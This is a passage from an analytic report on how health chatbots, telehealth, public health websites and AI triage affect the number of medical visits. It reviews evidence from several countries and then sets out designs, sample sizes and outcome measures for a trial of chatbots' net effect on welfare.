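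Unlike 111 call handlers, a chatbot that only answers questions cannot send an ambulance. If the extra ambulance incidents in the pilots came from the handlers' power to dispatch one, ordinary ChatGPT should lead to fewer extra incidents, because its users still have to call for an ambulance themselves. Amazon's assistant, which can book a consultation, is closer to 111, whose staff gave appointments to 21% of callers in the year to March 2026.

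Chatbot users also differ from people who contacted 111. Only about one in ten people who contacted 111 would otherwise have contacted nobody. People ask chatbots about much smaller worries, and often about nothing urgent, so the share who had no plan to seek care must be far higher. A chatbot therefore has more chances to prompt new visits and fewer to prevent them. In the United States, unlike in England, the price of a visit would deter some of the people it advised to go.

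For the NHS, the cost threshold applies to the AI triage it plans to add to its app, because it will have to pay for that tool alongside the telephone line and the website. The tool will have most of the features of 111 Online, including free care afterwards. The threshold does not apply to ChatGPT, which the NHS does not pay for. The NHS saves money on any visit ChatGPT prevents, provided that nobody else takes the slot and the patient does not come back sicker.

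## Telehealth, public health websites and AI in general practice

Telehealth is care from a doctor by telephone or video call. Unlike an NHS 111 call handler, the doctor can diagnose the problem and prescribe treatment. American insurers pay for many of these calls, so their billing records (claims) show how often people used telehealth and how their other visits changed.

### New visits in California

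In 2012 the California Public Employees' Retirement System began offering some members access to Teladoc, a company whose doctors take calls at any hour. Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues (2017), in *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending*, used insurance claims for over 300,000 patients from 2011 to 2013 to study care for acute respiratory illnesses. They estimated that 12% of the telehealth visits replaced a visit to another provider and that the other 88% were visits patients would not otherwise have made. Spending on these illnesses rose by $45 a year for each telehealth user.

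Insurance claims don't record what patients would have done without telehealth, so Ashwood and colleagues inferred it by comparing telehealth users with similar members who did not use the service. As an invented example, suppose two matched groups each made 50 ordinary visits in the year before Teladoc became available. The next year, one group makes 100 Teladoc visits and 38 ordinary ones, while the other again makes 50 ordinary visits. Teladoc replaced the 12 missing visits, and the other 88 Teladoc visits are new.

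According to Healthcare Innovation's *Health Affairs* (2017), a telehealth visit cost about half as much as a doctor's office visit and less than 5% as much as an emergency department visit. A hundred telehealth visits therefore cost as much as 50 office visits, but they replaced only 12 in-person visits. If four or five of those 12 had been to an emergency department, the service would have saved as much as it cost.

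Telehealth companies estimate that roughly 10% of visits are new, based on asking users what they would have done without the service. Ashwood and colleagues distrust such answers because someone who has just gone to the trouble of calling a doctor is likely to say they would have found another doctor rather than done nothing. If this is right, the NHS 111 survey, in which 10.3% of users said they would have contacted nobody, probably understates new demand too.

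The claims method is biased in the opposite direction. Ellegård, Kjellsson and Mattisson (2021) point out in *An App Call a Day Keeps the Patient Away?* that people use telehealth for sudden, short illnesses, which researchers can't predict from earlier records. In the invented example, the Teladoc users may have called because they caught bronchitis that year. Without Teladoc, they might have made 78 ordinary visits, not 50. Teladoc would then have replaced 40 visits, but the comparison would still show 12.

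### A twentieth birthday in Sweden

Ellegård and colleagues avoided this problem by using a price change unrelated to illness. Swedes could consult a doctor through a smartphone app for free until they turned 20, when the fee rose to about €25. People's health doesn't suddenly change when they turn 20, so a sudden change in visits at that age should be due to the fee.

The number of online consultations halved when patients turned 20 and began paying for them. To estimate how many of the lost consultations became in-person visits, the researchers measured how in-person visits changed at the same age. In one of the two regions studied, patients also began paying for in-person visits at 20, so the researchers subtracted the change among people who had turned 20 before the apps existed. They estimated that 45% of online consultations replaced an in-person visit to a doctor.

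This figure describes young adults who stop using the service when it costs €25. People who would pay the fee may have more serious problems, and more of them might otherwise have gone to a clinic. The other 55% is also not all new care. Ellegård and colleagues did not count visits to nurses or midwives as replaced, but midwives normally prescribe contraceptives in Sweden and the apps use doctors, so some of these consultations only moved work from a midwife to a doctor.

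The University of Gothenburg's *Online Doctors*, which describes the version of the study published in *The Economic Journal*, reports no measurable harm to patients and almost no change in the total cost of providing care, because online consultations are cheap enough to offset the extra volume. But in the working paper, Ellegård and colleagues calculated that the public health authorities were paying the app companies almost twice what an additional consultation cost to provide, so taxpayers did not benefit from the lower cost of online consultations.

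### When patients call their own doctor

In Israel, telehealth mostly meant a call with the patient's regular doctor. *The Impact of Increased Access to Telemedicine* (Zeltzer, Einav and colleagues, 2023) studied the country's largest health care provider before and after the first Covid lockdown in 2020. When the country reopened in May and June, patients whose doctors had adopted remote visits during the lockdown had 30% of their primary care visits remotely, compared with 8% for patients whose doctors had not.

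Patients with easier access to remote visits made 3.5% more visits in total, but the care they received in the 30 days after a first visit cost 5% less. Together, these changes imply that costs fell by a little under 2%. Doctors wrote slightly fewer prescriptions and referrals and saw patients again slightly more often. There was no sign of an increase in missed heart attacks, fractures or urinary infections.

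For every 100 visits by patients with little remote access (8 remote and 92 in person), patients with more access made 103.5 (about 31 remote and 72.5 in person). They made 23 more remote visits and 19.5 fewer in-person visits, which suggests that roughly 85% of the extra remote visits replaced in-person ones.

| Service | Study | Share of remote visits that replaced a visit in person |
|---|---|---|
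| Teladoc in California | Ashwood and colleagues | 12% |
| App doctors for young Swedes | Ellegård and colleagues | 45% |
| Patients' regular doctors in Israel | Zeltzer and colleagues | about 85%, calculated from their results |

More recent American data look closer to the Israeli findings than to those of the Teladoc study. *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023* (Mafi, Vangala and colleagues, 2026) used claims for over 3 million adults to compare regions where telehealth spread widely in 2020 with regions where it did not. The regions with the most telehealth had 2.4% fewer visits than those with the least, with a confidence interval from 8.1% fewer to 3.6% more (reported in AJMC, *Telehealth Didn't Break the Bank—and the Data Prove It*, 2026).

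That interval is narrow enough to be useful. Suppose the high-telehealth regions had ten additional remote visits for every 100 visits elsewhere. If 88% of those were new, total visits would have risen by about 9%, well outside the interval. If 30% were new, the rise would have been 3%, too small to distinguish from no change in this study. The spending estimate is much less precise, with an interval from a fall of 13.1% to a rise of 13.9%.

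Mafi said in a statement quoted by AJMC that telehealth so far seems to be replacing in-person visits more than expanding care. But a shortage of doctors would produce the same totals, because when doctors are fully booked, total visits stay flat even if many more people want care. U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *With telehealth coverage on the brink, study shows it hasn't driven up* (2026) describes a study of 60 million people in Medicare, the American public insurance for older and disabled people, in which total visits were stable or falling up to mid-2024. Lead author James Lee and his colleagues suggest that burned-out doctors offering fewer appointments may be part of the reason. Teladoc, by contrast, brought in doctors from outside the patient's usual practice, which left room for the total to grow.

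### Visits that lead to another visit

A remote doctor who cannot look in a patient's ear may have to send them to someone who can. U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Virtual "urgent care" may lead to higher rates of downstream follow-up care* compares about 28,700 telehealth visits for respiratory infections with 57,400 similar in-person visits. Within a week, 10.3% of the telehealth patients had further care, compared with 5.9% of the in-person patients. So telehealth led to between four and five extra visits per 100, which is much too few to explain why 88 in 100 visits were new in California. Most people who called Teladoc seem to have been satisfied with the call, and many would otherwise have waited for the cough to go away.

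*Short- and intermediate-term impact of DTC telemedicine consultations on subsequent healthcare consumption* (Dahlgren, Spånberg and colleagues, 2023) matched 50,430 users of online doctors in Stockholm with 98,914 people who had seen a doctor in person for the same diagnosis. Over the next six months, the online patients had an average of 1.10 further consultations, 14% more than the expected 0.96. Most of the increase came in the first month.

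Part of this increase may come from how the researchers chose the comparison group. They left out anyone who used an online doctor at any time in the study, including people who saw a doctor in person and then tried an app for the same cough. About 70% of the extra consultations in the first month were online, a kind the comparison group could not have. The app companies also earned a fee for every consultation, which gave them a reason to arrange another.

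When Dahlgren and colleagues separated the results by diagnosis, they found no significant difference in later consultations for urinary and genital problems, such as urinary tract infections. A doctor can often treat these problems from a description of the symptoms. For skin problems, the extra consultations continued for months.

### Information without a clinician

Public health websites are a closer precedent for chatbots than telehealth is, because they provide only information, while telehealth still provides a doctor. In March 2012 the Dutch College of General Practitioners launched Thuisarts, a free site that explains in plain language what to do about common complaints and when to contact a GP. It now covers more than 600 topics.

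Dutch researchers examined 18.1 million consultations by about 912,000 patients from 2009 to 2014. Monthly consultations per 1,000 patients were rising by 0.83 every month before the launch and fell by 0.79 every month afterwards. Two years after the launch, the rate was about 12% lower than if the old trend had continued.

About half of that 12% is predicted growth that didn't happen, so the estimate depends on whether the earlier growth would have continued for two more years. The whole country got the website at once, so there was no region without it to compare. As a comparison, the researchers instead used three topics that the site covered little or not at all, including head injuries, and found no change in consultations for them. But they chose two of the three after planning the study, and all three account for few visits.

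The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Dutch GPs had an estimated 675,000 fewer consultations in March 2014 than expected. The site had at most 2.9 million page views a month by then, so it would have had to prevent at least one consultation for every 4.3 page views. Many visitors must have read several pages, and others must have looked something up after seeing the doctor. The website may have caused some of the fall, but probably not all of it. About two-thirds of the fall was in telephone consultations, the only type with a statistically significant decline. That is what one would expect if the site answered simple questions that people used to ring their GP about.

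The Internet Doctor trial randomly gave people access to an advice website. Little and colleagues estimated that their site reduced GP consultations by 25%, but practice records showed almost no difference between people with access and those without.

Suziedelyte (2012), in *How does searching for health information on the Internet affect individuals' demand*, found by contrast that searching for health information online led people to visit health professionals more often, using American survey data from 2003 to 2007. Simply comparing people who searched with people who didn't could not have shown this, because people who are ill both search more and visit more. Suziedelyte therefore used differences in state telecommunications laws, which affected how easily people could get online. This method works only if those laws had no other connection with the use of health care, which is difficult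 to check.

The two findings can both be right, because the patients read different advice. Dutch patients used a single site where GPs explained which complaints could wait, while Americans searching in 2005 found whatever a search engine returned, including illnesses they had never considered. The content of the advice matters as much as easy access to it, and chatbots vary widely in how readily they recommend seeing a doctor.

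### Telephone calls and online forms in English practices

About 150 English practices have tried to reduce visits with a "telephone first" approach, in which a GP rings every patient who asks for an appointment. The ESTEEM trial, by contrast, covered only same-day requests. *Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice* uses workload records from 59 of the telephone first practices.

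| GP consultations per day per 1,000 patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 13.0 | 9.3 |
| Telephone | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| All | 16.5 | 21.8 |

Practices added about two and a half telephone consultations for each face-to-face one they avoided. Telephone consultations are shorter, so the time GPs spent consulting rose by only about 8%, though the true change could be anywhere from a 1% fall to a 17% rise. The records had no comparison practices, and results varied widely. Some practices greatly reduced their workload, while in others the new system "seemed to open floodgates of demand". It seemed to the researchers to work better in practices that were already well organised.

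Patients were much happier with how quickly they could speak to someone. But the hospital savings of about £100,000 a practice advertised in NHS England's literature did not appear. Compared with other practices, hospital admissions rose by 2% and the total cost of hospital care by about 1%.

Many practices now ask patients to fill in an online form, which staff read before deciding what to offer. *Digital Triage in General Practice*, a blog post by amcunningham72, compared English practices using NHS data for February 2026. The third of practices that received the most forms handled a combined 25.5 forms and answered calls a day per 1,000 patients, compared with 20.7 in the third that received the fewest. They provided only slightly more appointments, about 25 compared with 23, and 74% of their patients reported a good overall experience, compared with 80% in the third that received the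 fewest forms.

Practices under heavy pressure may be more likely to turn to forms, so the comparison can't show that forms caused the extra demand. The comparison also omits unanswered calls. In practices with few forms, staff answered only about half of the calls between 8 and 10 am, and some of the callers who gave up would have counted as demand if they could have sent a form.

Some of that hidden demand may be for care that patients need. In the most deprived fifth of areas, practices that used forms heavily found 50.4% of cancers through urgent referral, compared with 48.5% in practices that used them little. The difference is small, and it may arise because better-run practices tend to use forms more and refer patients more quickly. Still, it is one of the few results in this literature about a serious illness rather than the number of visits.

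### AI triage at one practice

The Groves Medical Centre in New Malden went further and let software make the decision. Patients answer a series of questions in its system, Smart Triage, which rates how urgent the problem is and offers suitable appointments to book. The system is closer to a symptom checker than to conversational AI. *AI-powered triage boosts patient access* (Griffiths, 2024) reports an NHS-funded evaluation by the consultancy Unity Insights, which covered October 2023 to February 2024.

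The wait for a routine appointment fell from 11 days to 3. The practice provided 8% more consultations a day without hiring anyone, and the software allocated 91% of appointments without help from staff.

Most of the shorter wait probably came from sorting patients differently. Before the change, 62% of patients got a same-day appointment, and afterwards 19% did, so the share of appointments open to everyone else rose from 38% to 81%. If same-day patients waited zero days and the others waited 11 days before the change and 3 days after, the average wait for all patients fell from about 4.2 days to 2.4, or 42%. That is a good result, but smaller than the advertised 73%. Some patients who now wait three days would have been seen the same day under the old system. Whether that is safe depends on how well the software recognises urgent problems, which the published figures don't cover.

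The reported move from 10-minute to 15-minute GP appointments also needs explaining. If every appointment became 50% longer and there were 8% more of them, the same staff would have had to provide 62% more consulting time. Doctors may have spent much less time on triage, or nurses and pharmacists may have taken more of the appointments. The evaluation compared one practice with its own past, so it can't separate the effect of the software from that of the reorganisation that came with it. The results provide little evidence on whether AI replaces clinical care, because these patients had all asked the practice for help already.

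### AI that drafts the doctor's reply

The largest study of language models and visits so far is *Fewer Visits, Longer Stays* (Wu, Bao and Sharda, 2026). It examines a tool that drafts answers for clinicians when patients send messages through a hospital's website or app. The study compared 267 American hospitals that adopted such a tool with 747 that had not done so in 2023. Visits fell by 12.5% at the adopting hospitals relative to the others, and the median time patients spent there rose by 12.2%.

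Wu and colleagues think that the tool resolves simple problems by message, so the patients who still come are sicker and stay longer. Both figures are consistent with this, since removing the shortest eighth of visits would make the typical remaining visit longer even if nothing changed for the patients who still came. The hospitals would also gain very little capacity, because 12.5% fewer visits that last 12.2% longer would reduce the total time patients spend in hospital by only about 2%.

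A hospital short of beds or nurses would show the same pattern without any AI, because patients would wait longer inside it and fewer would get in. Comparing changes over time removes fixed differences between the two groups, such as size or wealth, but it does not help if the early adopters were already changing in other ways. Hospitals that buy a new AI tool in its first year may also be expanding telehealth or moving minor procedures to outside clinics, and either would reduce visits. Wu and colleagues checked their result with a second statistical method, which helps only if that method avoids the same problem.

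There is also reason to doubt that drafting could have so large an effect. Clinicians were answering these messages before the tool arrived, so it only makes replies quicker or fuller. Most people who visit a hospital have not sent a message that could have replaced the trip. If only half of a hospital's clinicians used the drafts, visits to those clinicians would have had to fall by 25% to produce the average reduction of one visit in eight. A small reduction is plausible, but one this large is not, at least until someone links individual messages to whether a visit followed.

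Even if the whole effect is real, it would not show that chatbots reduce visits, because a clinician who knows the patient's history is responsible for each reply and can order a test or change a prescription in the same message.

### Why some services replace visits and others add to them

In Sweden, a €25 fee that starts at a set birthday halved the use of online doctors, so many of those consultations must have been worth little more to patients than the few minutes they took. When a service is free and immediate, people use it for problems they would not have taken to a clinic. Ashwood and colleagues suggest that new use grows with convenience. About 60% of visits to walk-in clinics in American shops were new, compared with 88% of visits to Teladoc, which patients can use from home. A chatbot is more convenient than either, so most health conversations with chatbots are probably about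 things that nobody would have taken to a doctor.

Each of those new telehealth contacts uses a doctor's time and produces a bill, but a conversation with ChatGPT does neither. If 88% of chatbot conversations were new, the cost to the health system would depend entirely on how many of them led to a visit.

That in turn depends on whether the service can provide all the care the patient needs. An online doctor can prescribe for a urinary infection, which may be why those patients needed no more follow-up than people seen in person. *Outcomes of In-Person and Telehealth Ambulatory Encounters During COVID-19* reports a similar divide among 40.7 million insured Americans, in which telehealth patients seemed to need additional follow-up for acute problems but not for chronic conditions. A chatbot that can't examine, test or prescribe is enough only when the patient needs nothing but information.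 It can replace a telephone call about how long a cold should last, but someone who needs antibiotics will still have to see or speak to a clinician.

The effect also depends on how much demand is unmet. Israeli patients could already see their own doctor, so remote visits mainly replaced in-person ones. Teladoc offered a doctor at any hour to people who might otherwise have waited until Monday or not gone at all. A cheap new route to care will mostly add visits where many people have been going without, and more of those visits are likely to be needed. There are more existing visits to replace where the doctor is free and easy to reach, as in the Netherlands.

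The same chatbot could therefore reduce calls to a Dutch GP and increase visits to an American clinic. The effect also depends on its owner's business. Ordinary ChatGPT resembles Thuisarts because it only provides information. Amazon's assistant also starts by providing information, but once it passes a customer to a clinician for $29, it is much more like Teladoc.

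## How to design a study of the net effect on welfare

Some studies so far have counted visits and others have assessed the advice, but hardly any have done both for people who had not yet decided whether to seek care. A single study could measure the net effect on welfare, but it would have to be very large and link chatbot use to medical records.

### What to compare

A trial comparing AI with no AI is no longer practical in most rich countries. In OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), three in five American adults said they had used AI tools for their health or healthcare in the past three months. Gallup's figure was a quarter, but even at that rate any control group would contain many chatbot users, and researchers can't forbid people from looking up their symptoms.

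Researchers can instead offer some people a particular chatbot and let the others keep using their current sources, including search engines, the NHS website and other chatbots. A health service deciding whether to put AI in its app needs this comparison. The comparison can't show how much chatbots as a whole have changed demand since 2022, because many people in the control group will have had AI advice too. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem in Sichuan by choosing a hospital whose mainly rural patients had little experience of AI, but results from there may not apply in London.

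The researchers then have to say which effect they mean. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study aims to estimate its estimand, and this study needs four of them:

| Estimand | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Effect of the offer (intention to treat) | Compare everyone offered the chatbot with everyone not offered it |
| Effect among users | Divide the effect of the offer by the difference in chatbot use between the two groups |
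| Effect on other patients | Compare people not offered the chatbot in practices where many others were with patients of practices where nobody was |
| Total effect | Compare all patients of practices where everyone was offered it with all patients of practices where nobody was |

The welfare formula adds up needed visits, unneeded visits and the effect on other patients. It requires the total effect of AI health advice, but most trials estimate only the effect of offering it.

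### Enrolling people before they decide

A trial that recruits people in the waiting room starts after they have decided to seek care, so it can't measure how AI advice affects that decision. The same is true of a trial that recruits people who are preparing for a visit, as Tan and colleagues did.

The researchers should recruit people from practice lists while those people are well, and ask permission to follow their medical records. Each week, the researchers text them to ask whether they have a new symptom. The first time someone reports one, they describe it in a few lines and say what they plan to do about it. A computer then randomizes each person, and half receive a link to the chatbot immediately. The researchers follow everyone for two weeks from that first report.

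This order has two advantages. People are more likely to open a link sent when they have a symptom than one sent months earlier. They also describe the symptom before the chatbot can influence their description, so clinicians can later use it to judge both groups on equal terms.

Asking people about their plans may itself make them reconsider, so the researchers should ask only a random half of the participants. Weekly messages will also miss people who collapse between messages and healthy people who start to worry only because of something a chatbot mentioned. To include them, the researchers should add a second level to the study, counting every visit by every patient of the participating practices.

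### Five designs and what each one assumes

| Design | Comparison | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement trial | People randomly offered the chatbot, and people not offered it | The offer affects visits only through use of the chatbot, and does not affect the control group |
| Practices or areas with varying shares offered access | Practices where, say, none, half or all of the patients get the offer | Effects stay inside the practice or area |
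| Staggered launch | Groups that get access earlier and later | Visits in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend |
| Eligibility cut-off | People just above and just below the limit | Nothing else changes at the limit |
| Outage | Hours without the chatbot, and similar hours with it | Nothing else unusual happened, and users had no good alternative |

All five are better than comparing people who choose to use a chatbot with people who don't, as Van Swearingen and colleagues did with the mental health chatbot Ash.

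In an encouragement trial, the offer is random, as it was in Sichuan, and people decide whether to accept it. The weak point is the assumption that the offer doesn't affect the control group. A practice might fill all 100 of its weekly appointments, half with patients who were offered a chatbot and half with patients who weren't. If the chatbot diverts five visits, five people who had been waiting take the free slots, on average half of them from each group. The researchers would then count 47.5 visits in one group and 52.5 in the other, and conclude that the chatbot cut visits by nearly 10%, even though the practice still sees 100 patients a week.

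To detect this, the researchers need practices where nobody is offered the chatbot. Each half of the patients there would make 50 visits, so the comparison would show that visits fell by 2.5 among people offered the chatbot, rose by 2.5 among their neighbours and did not change in total. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) describes the general method, a randomised saturation design. Researchers first assign each group of people a proportion to treat, then choose at random whom to treat within the group. This would be an ordinary trial within practices if every practice had the same proportion, and a trial of whole practices if every proportion were either 0% or 100%.

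*Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) argues that the two stages are unnecessary, because simple randomisation can identify the same effects. When researchers toss a coin for each person, the share treated varies from group to group by chance. The share varies enough in families, where none, one or all of the members might get the offer. In a practice with 10,000 patients, the share would nearly always fall between 49% and 51%, which is too little variation to estimate the effect on waiting times.

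The practice may also be too small a unit to randomise. Patients from dozens of practices share one emergency department, so a chatbot offered in one practice can shorten the wait for patients of another. The researchers could randomise whole hospital catchment areas instead, but they would then have far fewer units. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) proposes a design for effects that spread geographically, and reports gains in statistical power over a saturation design. Waiting lists also take months to adjust, so the researchers could repeat the randomisation over time to see how effects on others develop, as *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) suggests.

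### Launches, birthdays and breakdowns

The other three designs use events that researchers don't control. They are cheaper, and some can cover millions of people.

A staggered launch gives some people access before others. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before Australians got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares the countries over those weeks. It measures the effect of having access to the tool rather than of using it, because people who are keen to use it differ from everyone else.

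Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, took a similar approach to studying ChatGPT's web search, which OpenAI opened to people without an account on 5 February 2025. They compared American households that already used ChatGPT without an account with households that had used Google's Gemini. They detected no overall change in ordinary web searches, but households that had searched little before made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a fall of 36%. They also found that after households first adopted ChatGPT, searches rose briefly and then fell well below their old level. If doctor's visits behave like searches, a study that lasts a month or reports only an average could miss the effect or get its direction wrong.

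The launch of ChatGPT Health is a weak natural experiment. The first users came from a waiting list, and people who sign up early for a health chatbot are not typical. Android owners got the app months after iPhone owners, but comparing the two groups would reveal little because Android owners could already use the website and everyone had ordinary ChatGPT throughout.

The NHS has a better opportunity because it has not yet put AI triage in its app. If it drew lots to decide which areas get the tool first, the areas still waiting would provide the fair comparison group that the study of NHS 111 Online lacked.

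Researchers could compare people just above and just below an eligibility cut-off, such as the birthday at which online doctors stopped being free in Sweden. OpenAI limits its health feature to people aged 18 and over, so they could compare Americans on either side of that age. But many Americans also leave home and start making their own medical decisions at about 18, which could itself change how they use care. And 17-year-olds can ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions, so the two groups may differ little in their access to AI advice. Even an unbiased result would apply only to people of about 18, who rarely have serious conditions such as heart attacks.

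Outages take the chatbot away from everyone at once, which removes the problem of who chooses to use it. But they are short; Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* describes one that lasted 34 hours. Someone who can't reach ChatGPT on Tuesday may ask another chatbot or wait until Thursday. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that Italians got round even their country's 2023 block on ChatGPT by using Tor, software that hides a user's location, and that a sizable fall in output after the ban was short-lived. An outage study could show whether calls to NHS 111 jump when ChatGPT fails, but not whether anyone's health suffered.

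The best choice is probably a saturation trial across practices or areas, with the weekly messages nested inside it. It needs fewer doubtful assumptions than the other designs and is the only one designed to measure other patients' waits.

### How many people the study needs

Suppose that 20% of people with a new symptom see a clinician within two weeks, and that using the chatbot lowers this to 18%. A standard rule gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

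People per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Each group needs 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² people, where p is the usual share who make a visit and d is the difference to detect. If p is 20%, d is 2 percentage points, and everyone offered the chatbot uses it while nobody else does, this comes to 16 × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.02², or 6,400 people per group.

In Sichuan, only 17% of patients who had the link to the chatbot used it. At that rate, a two-point effect among users becomes a 0.34-point effect among everyone offered the chatbot. The sample size a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting this smaller effect takes about 35 times as many people as it would if everyone used the chatbot.

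| Difference in chatbot use between the groups | Effect of the offer on visits | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 2.0 points | 6,400 |
| 50 points | 1.0 point | 25,600 |
| 17 points | 0.34 points | about 220,000 |
| 10 points | 0.2 points | 640,000 |

The left-hand column shows why widespread chatbot use makes the trial harder. Suppose 40% of the control group consult a chatbot about their symptom anyway, and the offer raises this to 50% among those offered one. Only ten in every hundred people then use a chatbot because of the offer, so the trial needs 640,000 people per group. Those ten had also not used chatbots before, and they may respond differently from people who have regularly asked ChatGPT about their symptoms for two years.

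The difference in use between the groups can also shrink during the trial. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, the number of people who ask ChatGPT about health each week rose from 230 million to 300 million between January and July 2026. If use in the imaginary control group rose from 40% to 45% while the other group stayed at 50%, the number of people needed would rise to about 2.6 million per group.

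A chatbot company could avoid this problem by varying the advice instead of the access. It could give half of its users the usual chatbot and the other half a version with an added instruction to focus on safety. In tests on written cases, such an instruction greatly changed the error rates of some models. Everyone in both groups uses the chatbot, so detecting a two-point effect again requires only 6,400 people per group. The trial couldn't compare AI advice with no AI advice, but it could show whether more cautious advice leads to more visits and whether people needed them.

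Randomising whole practices is harder because their visit rates also differ for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose each practice has 10,000 patients, the offer again lowers visits by 0.34 points, and practices' usual visit rates typically vary by about 1.3 points around the average. The trial would need about 240 practices per group. Doubling the number of patients in each practice would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from differences between practices. Knowing each practice's visit rate from the year before would help far more. If the earlier rate explained 90% of those differences, about 45 practices per group would be enough.

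These numbers are large for a medical trial but not for a health service that already keeps patient records. The NHS expects its app's AI triage to reach 200,000 people in the first year. If it randomly chose 200,000 people to receive the offer and followed 250,000 others through their records, the study could detect the two-point effect even if only 17% accepted.

### What to measure

| Outcome | Measurement |
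|---|---|
| Visits of every kind | Linked records from family doctors, hospitals and NHS 111, plus a survey about pharmacies and private or online doctors |
| Need for care | Judgement by clinicians who don't know who was offered the chatbot |
| Delayed diagnoses | Days from first symptom to diagnosis, and stage at diagnosis for cancer |
| Avoidable admissions | Admissions for problems that earlier care usually keeps out of hospital, such as poorly controlled asthma |
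| Deaths | National death records, including deaths at home |
| Other patients' waits | Days until the next free routine appointment, and hours in the emergency department |
| Patients' time and money | Questions about travel, waiting, fees, lost pay and time spent with the chatbot |
| Anxiety | A short standard questionnaire before the advice, the next day and two weeks later |

The study needs records from more than one provider. The Sichuan trial counted return visits only to the same hospital, so a patient who went elsewhere looked the same as one who had recovered. Ada's study in Portugal lost track of more than half its participants for a similar reason.

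The researchers should follow participants' records for at least a year. Two weeks is long enough to see whether someone sought care, but a delayed cancer diagnosis can take much longer to appear. The longer follow-up would also reveal visits that the chatbot only postponed.

### Judging need in people who stayed at home

The main reason to collect a description of the symptom before anyone gets advice is that people who stay at home, unlike those who see a doctor, have no notes for a clinician to review. The people who stay at home matter most to the question of substitution.

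The researchers can give clinicians a random sample of these descriptions from both groups, including people who never sought care. At least two clinicians rate each description without knowing whether the person had the chatbot or what they did next. They judge whether a visit was worth its cost, given what the person could have known that day. A nurse then telephones the people in the sample to ask questions that their short typed descriptions don't answer. Later records allow a second judgement, based on what the illness turned out to be. The study should report both judgements, because staying at home can be a reasonable decision even if the illness later proves serious.

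A sample of moderate size gives only a rough answer. Suppose 10,000 people in one group stayed at home and the clinicians review 500 of them. If they decide that 10 needed care, the estimate for the whole group is 200, but the true number could be from about 100 to 365. The clinicians could narrow this range for the same amount of work by reviewing more of the people with worrying symptoms, such as chest pain or sudden headache, and fewer of those with colds.

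The telephone call can change the outcomes the study is measuring. If a nurse calls someone at home and finds signs of a stroke, the nurse has to send an ambulance, which can prevent the harm the study meant to count. The judgement of whether the person needed care is still valid, because it concerns their situation before the call. For deaths and delayed diagnoses, researchers should rely on data from participants who were not called.

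### Harm too rare for a trial to count

OpenAI's Ashley Alexander told reporters in July that the company's latest GPT-5 models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, Fierce Healthcare reported. If that is true of real conversations and 2% of users have an emergency, the chatbot would miss about one of the 128 emergencies among 6,400 users. A trial of that size would be too small to show whether the chatbot harms more people than it saves.

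Larger trials have the same problem. If one person in 10,000 normally dies or suffers lasting harm because care came too late, a trial would need about 235,000 people per group to detect a doubling of that risk, even with full take-up. With 17% take-up, it would need nearly six million per group.

Researchers can learn more by identifying everyone in the trial areas who had a heart attack, stroke, burst appendix or severe infection, and measuring how long each person waited between the first symptom and treatment. Delays are much more common than deaths, so a smaller study can detect a change in them. The researchers must include people who died before reaching hospital, because leaving them out could make a dangerous chatbot look safe. With permission, they could also read what the chatbot told each patient beforehand. The lawsuits against OpenAI offer the same kind of evidence, but only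 for the few cases where families found a lawyer, while this study would cover every case in an area.

To estimate the effect on deaths, the researchers would have to combine these delays with existing evidence on how much each hour of delay affects the risk of death, and publish their assumptions. The result would be a range. If the range includes both a net gain and a net loss, the researchers should report that they don't know which it is.

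### Putting a value on the outcomes

Researchers need a common unit to add up deaths, delays, wasted visits and worry. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in a state people rate as half as good counts as 0.5. At an illustrative £25,000 per QALY, the £50,000 assigned earlier to treating a heart attack promptly corresponds to two QALYs.

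A common unit lets a study compare brief anxiety in many people with serious harm to one. Suppose an alarming answer lowers someone's quality of life by 0.05 for two weeks. That is a loss of about 0.002 QALYs, or £48. Across 1,000 people, the loss is £48,000, nearly as much as from one missed heart attack. Reassurance counts as a gain in the same way, and with so many users either effect could matter. The usual questionnaires ask how people feel today, so a study that sent them only at the start and after six months would record neither.

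Staff time freed by an avoided visit counts as a saving only if nobody else takes the appointment. Researchers should also decide how to value outcomes such as patients' time and anxiety before seeing the results. A higher value on time or a lower one on anxiety could turn a small loss into a gain, and companies with a product to sell would have an incentive to choose those values.

### Results by income and access to a doctor

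A chatbot may lead uninsured people to seek care they had been going without, while keeping well-insured people from making visits they didn't need. The average effect on the number of visits could then be zero. The study should report how many needed and unneeded visits the chatbot prompted and how many of each it prevented, separately by income and by whether people have a regular doctor they can see within a few days.

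A trial needs about four times as many participants to detect a difference in effect between two halves of the sample as it needs to detect an overall effect of the same size. Researchers should choose a few comparisons in advance, because if they test twenty groups, at least one will probably appear to respond differently by chance.

Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues found in *AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026) that few studies of AI triage report results by age, ethnicity, language or deprivation. They suggest setting limits beforehand, such as a gap of no more than five percentage points between groups in the share of urgent cases that the tool catches, and reviewing the model if the gap is wider.

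Two details could distort the comparison between income groups. In July 2026, free users of ChatGPT got GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users got the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, so poorer people may have received worse advice even though both groups used ChatGPT. Economists also often value people's time at their wage, which makes an hour saved for a lawyer worth more than an hour saved for a cleaner. The study should use one hourly value for everyone, or at least show the results both ways.

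### The two British studies under way

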